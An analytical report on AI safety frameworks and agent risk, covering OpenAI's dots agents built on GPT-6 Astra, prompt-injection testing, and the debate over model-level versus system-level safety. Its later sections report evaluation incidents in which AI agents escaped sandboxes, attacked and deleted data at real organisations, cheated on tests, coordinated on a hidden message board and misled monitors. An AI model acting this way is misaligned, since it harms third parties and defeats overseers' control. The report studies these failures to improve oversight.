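The remaining rates were about the same as those without browsing, so OpenAI concluded that browsing had probably not improved the model's hacking ability. The filter may slightly understate that ability, since the model could have solved some of those puzzles without the hints. Browsing did help on the unpublished virology questions, where the model found useful background online, as a user could. A test without browsing would have missed this genuine ability of the system.

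For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI dealt with this partly by turning browsing off in the cybersecurity tests. That measures the model more cleanly but leaves out one of the product's main features. Browsing also complicated the scoring of a set of factual questions. The agent scored 91.4% and o3 with browsing scored 95.4%, but OpenAI found cases where the agent's more thorough research had turned up possible errors in the expected answers.

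### Which rule each launch fits

None of the cards specifies which rule required the assessment. Besides its rule about doublings of effective compute, the first version of the framework required OpenAI to run evaluations as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change". Operator fits this second rule because OpenAI described visual browsing as a new frontier capability. Deep research fits it more easily because its new model did far better than o1 on the university-level puzzles.

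ChatGPT agent came under the second version, and the clause on new frontier models covers it most clearly. The clause on agentic systems fits less well, because it requires a "substantial increase in the capability frontier" and OpenAI justified the High rating by citing an "incremental improvement". The clause on changed deployment conditions concerns existing models, so it doesn't really apply. All three products used newly trained weights, so OpenAI would probably have had to assess them even under a rule that covered only models.

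## OpenAI's dots: an agent product that takes its model's rating

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, a set of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. ChatGPT agent had received its own risk rating in 2025, but OpenAI gave dots Astra's existing ratings and focused on how the agents behaved and whether the safeguards still worked. Reusing Astra's rating was sound for cybersecurity, because Astra was already at the highest level. It is harder to justify for AI self-improvement, where Astra had not reached even the lower threshold and OpenAI's assessment of dots has no entry for that category.

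### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI gives the rating to the model, but the rating describes what the model could do once somebody had equipped it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) says that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's best evidence came from testing Astra as part of a system. Its security experts gave Astra two hardened, widely used targets: a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra worked in the standard harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents (agents that take on parts of a job). The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

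Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. According to OpenAI, opening a single HTML file would have allowed the attack to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the user's computer. Astra took no more than 12 hours to find a way to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

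The automated tests support the same conclusion. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because Astra's training data probably included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time and used two previously unreported flaws. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, succeeded at most 5.5% of the time.

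The Critical threshold requires this kind of ability against "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from a small number of targets. Irregular, a security company that ran its own tests, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened system. The higher rating was still the sensible choice, because a model that can break a current public browser without help is close to the threshold.

The product most customers get won't do any of this. The benchmark results OpenAI charted came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which is for vetted security defenders and comes with fewer refusals. With that access, Astra completed 92% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. A rating based on the ordinary product would have been far lower and useless for deciding how well to guard the weights.

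OpenAI also rated Astra High in biology and chemistry and below High in AI self-improvement.

### What dots can do

Dots closely resemble the always-on assistant that the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, built on old weights. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each agent has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, can work directly on its owner's laptop. The owner sets a goal, and the agent works toward it without instructions at every step. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

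While an agent looks for work on its own initiative, it can read the owner's apps but can't send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must first pass auto-review, a check by a separate model. Owners can also set what OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls Custom Rules. A monitoring system can pause or stop an agent.

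That week OpenAI also announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model, over security worries (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*). Meanwhile, it released an ambitious new product on the existing model.

OpenAI described dots as a modest technical step. In an appendix added to Astra's system card on launch day, it wrote that dots use existing model and agent capabilities, and that persistence and teams of agents "are not new". The new element was a time budget, a setting that guides how long an agent works. By this description, dots would hardly count as a "substantial increase in the capability frontier", the condition under which OpenAI's framework covers an agentic system. The clause on changed deployment conditions fits much better, for the same reasons it fitted Heron's assistant.

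### A short capability assessment and a long safeguards assessment

The capability assessment for dots has two entries. In each, OpenAI restates Astra's rating and refers readers to the tests it had run on Astra. OpenAI reports no new test of how well dots can hack or help with biology.

| Category | Astra's rating | Entry for dots | Thresholds still above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Rating restated | None |
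| Biological and chemical | High | Rating restated | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | None | High and Critical |

OpenAI presumably carried over the self-improvement result too, since it concluded that Astra as a model was below High. But it gave no reason for leaving the category out.

OpenAI did much more work on safeguards. It prepared an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the protections were sufficient for dots' public launch. The launch therefore received a separate safety decision, though not a separate rating. This matches OpenAI's framework, which separates a model's rating from the case for a deployment's safeguards.

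OpenAI added or changed some safeguards for dots. It wrote a confirmation policy that tells an agent when it must stop and ask its owner, added instructions about dots to auto-review, and extended Astra's misalignment monitoring to the new harness. It did not change the monitors against weapons and hacking requests.

### Attacks through the inbox

OpenAI tested how dots handles malicious email by giving it simulated inboxes of 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. GPT-Red knew the agent's task, tools and confirmation policy. It used realistic sender identities and tried to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. Over 100 runs, the agents received 16,600 attack emails, and OpenAI scored none as successful.

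How much reassurance this gives depends on what counts as a separate trial. If an agent passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

Treating every email as a trial gives a limit of about 0.02% per attack. But the 166 attacks in an inbox were hardly independent, because an agent that spotted a few might have become warier of the rest. If each inbox is one trial, the limit is about 3% per inbox. That is still a good result, but much less striking than one from 16,600 independent trials.

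In a second version of the test, GPT-Red repeatedly refined one email, using the agent's replies as feedback. Each attempt went to a fresh agent, so earlier attempts could not make it wary. OpenAI recorded no successes in 2,638 attempts across 100 such chains of refinements.

OpenAI had trained Astra against attacks from GPT-Red, and neither version can show how dots would cope with a different kind of attacker. Gray Swan, an adversarial testing company, tested Astra with safeguards enabled against its own collection of 1,810 attacks. It estimated that 8.5% of them would succeed at least once in 15 tries. Those tests covered coding, tool use and computer use outside the dots harness, so the figure doesn't apply directly to dots, but it makes a true rate near zero less plausible.

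Human testers found weaknesses in dots. They posed as colleagues, shopping sites and other automated agents, and tried to extract data or get outsiders added to internal meetings. Hidden instructions and malicious attachments mostly failed. The agents were weaker at handling sensitive disclosures and at checking with the owner when needed, so OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios. OpenAI launched dots while it was still addressing some known vulnerabilities. It considered this acceptable because the attacks generally took a lot of preparation, needed either a very permissive owner or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

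### How the agents behave unprompted

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cause harm without an attacker. It ran Astra in both the dots and Codex harnesses, in simulated workplaces with messaging, email and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes easy. Astra showed severe misalignment 0.84% of the time in the dots harness, slightly less than in the Codex harness.

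The two setups differed in more than the harness. The dots runs used the new confirmation policy, while the Codex runs used Codex's default one, and the dots harness also gave the policy higher priority among the agent's instructions. The result therefore supports the conclusion that moving Astra from Codex to dots did not make severe misbehaviour noticeably more common in these scenarios. It doesn't show that the dots harness is safer, since the stricter instructions could explain the whole difference.

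The 0.84% rate is also not a forecast of real use. OpenAI picked cases that were likely to go wrong, which would make the rate too high. But it adapted the scenarios from tests for another product, ChatGPT Work, so they may not include failures peculiar to an agent that works unsupervised for weeks.

Two newer tests address that situation. In the first, something changed partway through the agent's task, such as the owner revoking a permission. The agents responded properly in 45 of 49 episodes (91.8%), including all 17 in which a permission changed explicitly. OpenAI considered the boundaries somewhat ambiguous in the other four. With so few episodes, the true pass rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%, and even the perfect score on explicit changes is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. The results rule out an agent that routinely ignores a revoked permission, but not one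 that does so occasionally.

The other test produced the most worrying result in the appendix. Each episode had an opening task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, all in the same persistent workspace. The owner often changed the agent's permissions between tasks without announcing it, so the agent had to work them out from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, but it flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of episodes with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten.

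Some increase is unavoidable, because more tasks mean more chances to slip. Suppose that each task has the same chance *q* of producing a violation. An episode with five intervening tasks has seven in all, so

1 − (1 − *q*)^7 = 0.086,

which gives *q* ≈ 1.3%. Over twelve tasks, the same *q* would produce a violation in about 14% of episodes, well short of the observed 19.7%. The agents may therefore become more likely to overstep on each task as their history gets longer, although random variation could account for some of the gap.

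This matters for an agent sold as one that never stops. At a constant 1.3% per task, the chance of at least one violation in 100 tasks would be about 72%. The rate should be lower in real use, because OpenAI built the episodes around unannounced changes. The violations it found also had limited consequences, and it got better results in the twelve-task version when it gave the model an explicit reasoning budget. Still, a single-task test would not have revealed the pattern at all, even in the final product.

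OpenAI used simulated-time tests to try to isolate the effect of persistence. It gave Astra a clock, a way to wait and a time budget of between four minutes and one year, then repeated several tests it had already run on the model. Astra continued despite a warning in 17.2% of runs with the four-minute budget and 15.0% with the one-year budget, so extra time apparently didn't make this behavior more common. OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting was unfamiliar to the model, and that Astra spent less simulated time on the tasks, so it may have been less engaged. A simulated year also lacks most of what makes a real one difficult, such as months of accumulated notes, half-finished jobs and changing instructions.

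Dots had perfect scores in two further tests. In 151 tasks, OpenAI sent dots misleading notifications that encouraged unjustified conclusions or actions, and saw no misaligned response. It also placed a message board full of improper instructions where the agents would find it. In the main tests, Astra had engaged with the board in 27% of runs without following the instructions, but dots never engaged with it. OpenAI's confirmation policy for dots restricts contact with outside agents, and this product rule probably explains why the same model behaved differently.

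### Whether the old safeguards still worked

Because dots reuse Astra's misuse monitors, OpenAI had to check that the monitors worked in the new harness. It sent cybersecurity requests through both harnesses and compared how often the safeguards blocked them.

| Type of request | Blocked in dots | Blocked in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development and red-teaming | 92% | 92% |
| High-risk cyber activity | 87.5% | 85% |

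The similarity is useful evidence that the move to dots did not break the safeguards. The 2.5-point difference is too small to mean much. In a set of 40 requests, for example, it would be one request.

The comparison can't show that the protection is strong enough. One in eight high-risk requests got past the blocks in dots, and a patient attacker can rephrase a request or divide it into harmless-looking parts. A dot could make dividing a request easier because it remembers earlier work and can spread a project over weeks. OpenAI's wider case also relies on spotting and banning suspicious accounts, which a test of individual requests doesn't measure.

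OpenAI tested auto-review separately. It took records of dots that its employees had used and edited them so that an action became forbidden, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the owner had allowed it. There were 30 examples in each of six categories, including data disclosure, destructive actions and spending money. Auto-review generally did well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear what the owner had authorised. Dots also tended to overstep in such situations in the long chains of tasks, so the two layers may fail together more often than their separate results suggest.

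### When a borrowed rating is sound

A model's rating depends on the best performance that testers managed to draw out of it in any harness they tried. Call that performance *R*, call the model's performance inside the new product *P*, and let *T* be the next threshold up. The product needs a different rating only if

*R* < *T* ≤ *P*.

OpenAI skipped the capability tests for dots, but they could not have changed the cybersecurity rating. There is no *T* for cybersecurity, because Astra was already rated Critical and no test of dots could have produced a higher rating. Limits on dots would not have justified a lower rating either, since the rating assumes a properly equipped model.

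A top rating can't rise any further if the danger increases. If dots made a sophisticated attack ten times cheaper, Astra would still be rated Critical. Once a model reaches the top level, only the safeguards assessment can reflect such changes, so it was important that OpenAI wrote a new report for dots instead of relying on the one for Astra.

Biology is less clear, because Astra was rated High and could in principle have become Critical inside a more capable product. It scored below the indicative threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses for Critical biology, mostly by a wide margin. On a test of predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, for example, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. More time and more apps probably wouldn't close gaps that large. But these tests mostly measure prediction and design, while OpenAI's list of bottlenecks for Critical also includes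 operational help and laboratory automation. An agent that can write to suppliers and follow up for weeks might well help more with those. The carried-over rating is probably right, but OpenAI should have explained why.

The case for applying Astra's rating to dots is weakest for self-improvement, because Astra was below both thresholds. OpenAI's tests in this category were fairly short or narrow. In one, Astra had five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open-source model. In another, it solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which was below the indicative threshold for High. Dots offer longer runs, new kinds of interaction and different scaffolding, and OpenAI warns in the same card that these could all bring out more ability than its tests had found.

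OpenAI was also already using dots for related work. Riley reports that the agents start investigating as soon as somebody posts a bug in the company's Slack. Dots might still not have reached High, because Astra had already worked with tools and subagents in Codex, and the dots harness may add little beyond persistence. But OpenAI had both harnesses running and could have checked without much trouble by repeating the debugging test in the new one.

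The same problem would arise in cybersecurity if OpenAI ran dots on a weaker model. GPT-6 Sol is rated High but not Critical, and OpenAI has already run it in the dots harness for comparison. Sol's results on recent browser flaws suggest it is far from Critical, but an assessment that only restated its High rating would not show whether it could reach Critical by working for weeks with subagents. OpenAI would need to test Sol in a harness at least as strong as the one in dots, as it arguably did for Astra when it allowed 64 subagents and more than a day of work.

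### The same launch under three frameworks

Anthropic and Google would have had different duties if each had already assessed an identical model, released it on 3 September and launched dots on the same weights on 29 September.

| Framework | New assessment before launch? | When the agents would next come up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Very likely for the safeguards, doubtful for capabilities | Before launch |
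| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No | In a later Risk Report, possibly not until late April 2027 |
| Google, version 3.1 | No new capability assessment, but arguably a safeguards review | Before launch if a new product counts as a deployment; otherwise no fixed date |

The strongest argument for a new assessment under OpenAI's framework is that the Safeguards Report for Astra no longer reasonably applied. That report covered a model that people used through chat, coding tools and OpenAI's API. It could not have fully covered agents that find their own work and read their owners' email around the clock. The framework gives less reason to repeat the capability tests, and OpenAI didn't repeat them.

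Anthropic's policy would require nothing at launch, because the model would be no more capable than one the company had already analysed. The late April date assumes a coverage date of 28 September, so the agents would fall to the following Risk Report. Even then, the model's hacking ability would not count towards a threshold, because the policy no longer has one for cyberattacks. The later report might focus more on how the company's own staff used the agents, because heavy reliance and access to sensitive assets are part of the policy's misalignment threshold.

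Under Google's framework, the answer depends on whether dots would count as a new external deployment, which was also unclear for Heron's assistant. A model with Astra's abilities would very probably have reached Google's critical level for cyber risk, so a new deployment would need a safeguards review. Access to thousands of apps and people's laptops is clearly relevant to that review. A cautious company would do the review in either case, but a hurried one could argue that none was needed because it had already released the model on 3 September.

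Additional training would change Google's position more than any new permission would. If the developer had post-trained the model to use time budgets, the result would be a new version, and Google would typically check whether the model's abilities had changed.

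## The argument that agent risk exists only in the whole system

OpenAI could reuse Astra's ratings for dots because it treats dangerous ability as something a model has, whatever product it runs in. Critics argue that an AI's danger depends on what it can access, who uses it and which permissions it has, so testing the model means testing the wrong thing.

The criticism can be a strong claim, that a model on its own has no agentic risk to measure, or a weak one, that tests of a model miss part of the risk. The strong claim would make Astra's Critical rating close to meaningless. A developer could accept the weak claim and keep all its current model tests, as long as it added something to cover the rest of the risk. In 2026, models under test broke into the systems of real companies, and investigators' later findings count heavily against the strong claim and in favour of the weak one.

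### Where the argument comes from

The best-known version of the argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). In its main example, a criminal asks a model for a phishing email. The email is ordinary and simply mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to that page, so it could avoid helping phishers only by refusing to write any emails. A similar problem arises when a terrorist asks general questions about biology, or when a propagandist asks for accurate news summaries and adds the misleading context afterwards.

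Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in things like email scanners. They still recommend red teaming models (deliberately trying to get harmful results from an AI) as an early warning of what attackers could do with the best ones, and suggest that testers may need to build better attack software to do this. This is elicitation, though they don't call it that, and it is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

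The essay is mostly about misuse, and it acknowledges that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. Agents somewhat weaken the argument about misuse and strengthen the one about accidents. An agent that builds the fake login page as well as the email has enough context to recognise the fraud, unless the criminal splits the job between two agents. But an agent can also cause an accident with no criminal involved, and the damage depends on what the agent has access to.

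McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. Work on frontier AI usually starts further "upstream", with questions that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

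Researchers at Google DeepMind have extended the argument from one agent to many. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that produces a financial report. One searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator puts the report together. The group can do financial analysis although none of its members can do it alone. Tomašev and colleagues think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of more limited agents with different tools and scaffolds.

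A group of agents may also do harm that nobody could predict from testing each agent alone, for example by colluding. A better coordinator could suddenly make the group more capable without any new model, and there might be no clear moment when it crossed a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and keeping agents in controlled markets separated from the open internet. They want these measures in addition to safeguards on each agent, so they make a version of the weak claim.

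The Institute for Security and Technology makes another version of this argument. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview, it argues that pre-deployment tests are still necessary but can't be the "center of gravity" for control, which has to move towards staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Gertler and colleagues come closer to the strong claim when they say that a model on its own is not an agent, but that is a point about definitions. Someone can accept it and still want to know what the model would do with tools.

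### The premises and the gap

None of these works defends the strong claim in full, but it is easy to build from premises that most people in the debate would accept:

1. An agent does harm by acting.
2. A model can act only through the tools and permissions that a system gives it.
3. Tools and permissions vary from product to product and are not in the weights.

A thing can have a property that shows only under certain conditions, so it doesn't follow that only systems have agentic risk. Dynamite in a locked shed hurts nobody, but a chemist can measure how much energy it would release without knowing where anyone plans to use it.

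The same point can be put more exactly. Let *R*(*m*, *s*) be the expected harm when model *m* runs in system *s*. The premises show that *R* depends on *s*. But once testers settle on a set *S* of systems that people could realistically build, they can ask about the worst case:

*R*max(*m*) = the highest value of *R*(*m*, *s*) for any *s* in *S*.

With *S* fixed, this number depends only on the model, so there is something about the model to measure.

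The weak claim still holds. Heron could have a high worst case and still be harmless in a chat window but dangerous in an assistant, and *R*max doesn't distinguish the two. Besides, developers mostly test ability, and limiting ability doesn't necessarily limit harm, because a mediocre agent with the password to a company's payroll could do more damage than a brilliant one without access to anything.

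### What the replies defeat

Defenders of model testing can point out that a worst-case test, which runs the model in the best available scaffold, already covers most products, at least until somebody builds a better scaffold. This point refutes the strong claim but only narrows the weak one, because the test gives no information about what a particular product can reach.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that developers would build the best attack software they could, because a developer might discover a danger it couldn't fix and then have to admit it. They therefore wanted outsiders to lead the testing. Developers have done better than this argument predicts. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra up to 64 subagents and rated it Critical partly because of the results. But developers still have an incentive to hold back, which is a good reason to ask who built the scaffold when a developer reports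 that its model is below a threshold.

Stolen or released weights are an even clearer problem for the strong claim, because they are dangerous before anyone has built a system around them. They also limit how far a developer can act on the weak claim, because the developer can't test a system that someone else has yet to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson about released weights. They argue that if the defences have to be outside the model anyway, open and closed release may not differ much in safety. They grant that the owner of a closed model can monitor its use and catch misuse afterwards. They also cite joint work that found little added risk from open models in automated vulnerability detection. That conclusion would be hard to reach now about a model as capable as Astra.

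Another reply is that developers can't test every system their customers build. If customers can connect an agent to any combination of 20 apps, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, before anyone changes a permission. This rules out replacing model tests with tests of every system, but it refutes neither claim, because the risk could lie entirely in systems that are too numerous to test.

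Finally, if training has left Heron inclined to ignore limits when a task gets hard, every product built on Heron starts with that tendency. Testers can look for it before any product exists, so the strong claim fails here too. The weak claim still holds, because a product's instructions and controls can greatly change how often the tendency appears.

Cullen O'Keefe answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with much of their essay but argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The 2026 incidents support this modest conclusion well.

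### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of past tests and found three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It reported the results in September.

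All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts set no limits on where the model could search and stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's products because the exercises were meant to measure what the underlying model could do.

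| Model | What happened | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
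| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Wrongly concluded that they were a replica, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which is nearly the system-level argument. On this account, the main fault lay in the setup, and the models arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation because the prompt had told them there was no internet. Anthropic added that the models had used only basic methods, so even perfectly measuring their top ability would not have revealed this danger.

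By September, Anthropic still believed that the incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network, but it now also faulted the models for recklessness and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It admitted that it should not have inferred the models' beliefs from their written reasoning.

The change was based on experiments. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the original evidence without the history were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from real systems. Opus 4.7 responded better to a different change, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised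 the attack.

Anthropic also put several models through a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the environment was the same, the gap is good evidence of a difference between the models, which the strong claim rules out. The exact rates are less certain because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

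These figures suggest that replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would have cut the rate of harmful actions in this exercise by roughly 63% ((80 − 30) / 80). Isolating the real network would have prevented all the outside harm with any model, as long as the isolation held.

Training can produce this kind of behaviour too. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It did not misbehave as much before that training.

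Faults in the model can also weaken the system around it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But one set of monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled those monitors too. An assessor who checked the model and the monitors separately could easily have missed this weakness.

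### The same model with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had an incident with Mythos 5 in July, separate from Anthropic's four. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its tests deliberately allow open internet access and switch off some safety filters. This incident therefore did not result from a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted.

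A different tester designed this setup, and Mythos 5 again attacked real targets while reasoning that they were simulated. This supports the reply that a model's tendencies carry over from one system to another. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it stated that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

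UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, but that alignment failures still contributed to the incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's case differs from Anthropic's because OpenAI had closed off direct internet access and its models got around the controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened during a very hard cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, but they found unknown flaws in shared software, left messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test, and they obtained some private data. The model mainly responsible was an internal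 research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, blamed both the models and the setup. It said the models had cheated, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The test itself encouraged some of this. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore

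(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had also left off the safeguards its products have. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The incident also poses a difficulty for the strong claim because it makes it harder to treat the model and its environment separately. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, which might well have contained a weaker model. A sandbox's security depends on the abilities of the model inside it, so an assessor can't judge the environment without knowing what the model can do.

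It is also unusually good evidence for the argument about groups of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Together, the agents reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They often did so because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. One agent began coordinating the others on its own initiative and, while active, gave out about a tenth of all assignments.

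Tomašev and colleagues had emphasised specialists with complementary skills. But many of the agents in this incident were copies of one model working on the same test, so a group of similar agents can apparently outperform its individual members.

This weakens the reply that one test in the best scaffold covers most products. If the agents had stayed isolated, as OpenAI intended, the results would have shown what each could do alone but not what hundreds could do together. Testers could include groups in the set *S*, but they would have to guess how large and well organised those groups would be.

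Even so, the group's behaviour came partly from the weights. OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of communicating began in training where it allowed them to work together, then spread to settings where it did not. Some agents also read the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to join the others.

### When the test is the dangerous system

All of these incidents happened during tests, not product launches, so a rule requiring developers to assess each new product would not have caught them. One reason for the tests was to assess new models. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

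The incidents also show that the setup for an elicitation test can be more dangerous than the products the test is meant to help assess. Anthropic said in July that running models without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained.

Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment before the model can carry them out. It also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the sandbox is sealed, check that the task has a solution, monitor each run live, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. These practices apply in full when partners use their own harnesses for cybersecurity tests, but they don't apply to customers using models with safeguards. Anthropic is also working on the models themselves by adding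 tests for recklessness and biased reasoning.

OpenAI acted most directly against the model when it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, as OpenAI (2026) reported in July. It also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Many of its other changes concern environments and activities. It strengthened the isolation of its sandboxes and networks, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

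OpenAI also now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used in the work it covers. The rule depends on the model's capability and whether it has tools, not on whether it will be launched, so an OpenAI researcher who gives Astra a terminal for an experiment must have monitoring in place.

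## How much tools and scaffolding add to dangerous capabilities

A developer that rates a model once and reuses the rating assumes that nobody will later build a much better scaffold than the one in its tests. This assumption seems fairly safe for software tasks, because recent models gain little when testers replace a simple scaffold with an elaborate one. They gain far more when testers give a bare model proper tools or let it work longer. In cybersecurity, those gains could be large enough to change a rating.

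### Measuring the gain

The scaffold gain is the difference in a model's success rate between two scaffolds, with the weights held fixed.

*Codex CLI in Practice* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, lists scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks for agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% with the ForgeCode scaffold and 80.2% with the TongAgents scaffold, a difference of 1.8 percentage points.

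The gain from switching scaffolds depends on which two are compared and on the tasks, as well as on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 did six times as well in Cursor as in OpenCode on the SWE-Bench Mobile tasks, but METR found almost no difference between two other scaffolds for the same model on METR's own tasks. A weak starting scaffold also makes any improvement look bigger.

### What an attacker could add for $36

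Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker with little money and no outside help could improve a hacking agent. They put an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, in an existing scaffold and tested it on 36 hacking puzzles written for high school students. The attacker could use eight GPU-hours on high-end H100 AI chips, at a cost of less than $36.

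They allowed five kinds of improvement:

- more attempts at each puzzle
- more steps within an attempt
- instructions that the model revised after each failure
- a workflow that the model redesigned using practice puzzles
- further training on the model's own successful attempts

The agent started with a 58% success rate on a single attempt. The best method, revising the instructions after each failure, improved this by more than 40% in relative terms. The final rate was therefore at least 81% (0.58 × 1.4), or about eight more puzzles solved out of 36.

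Some of this gain came from allowing more attempts. The starting figure is for one attempt, while the final one counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. If every puzzle had the same 58% chance, a second attempt alone would raise the rate to 1 − 0.42² ≈ 82%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so a second attempt would add less than that. Revising the instructions also worked better than just repeating the attempt. The further training doesn't count as a scaffold gain because it changes the weights.

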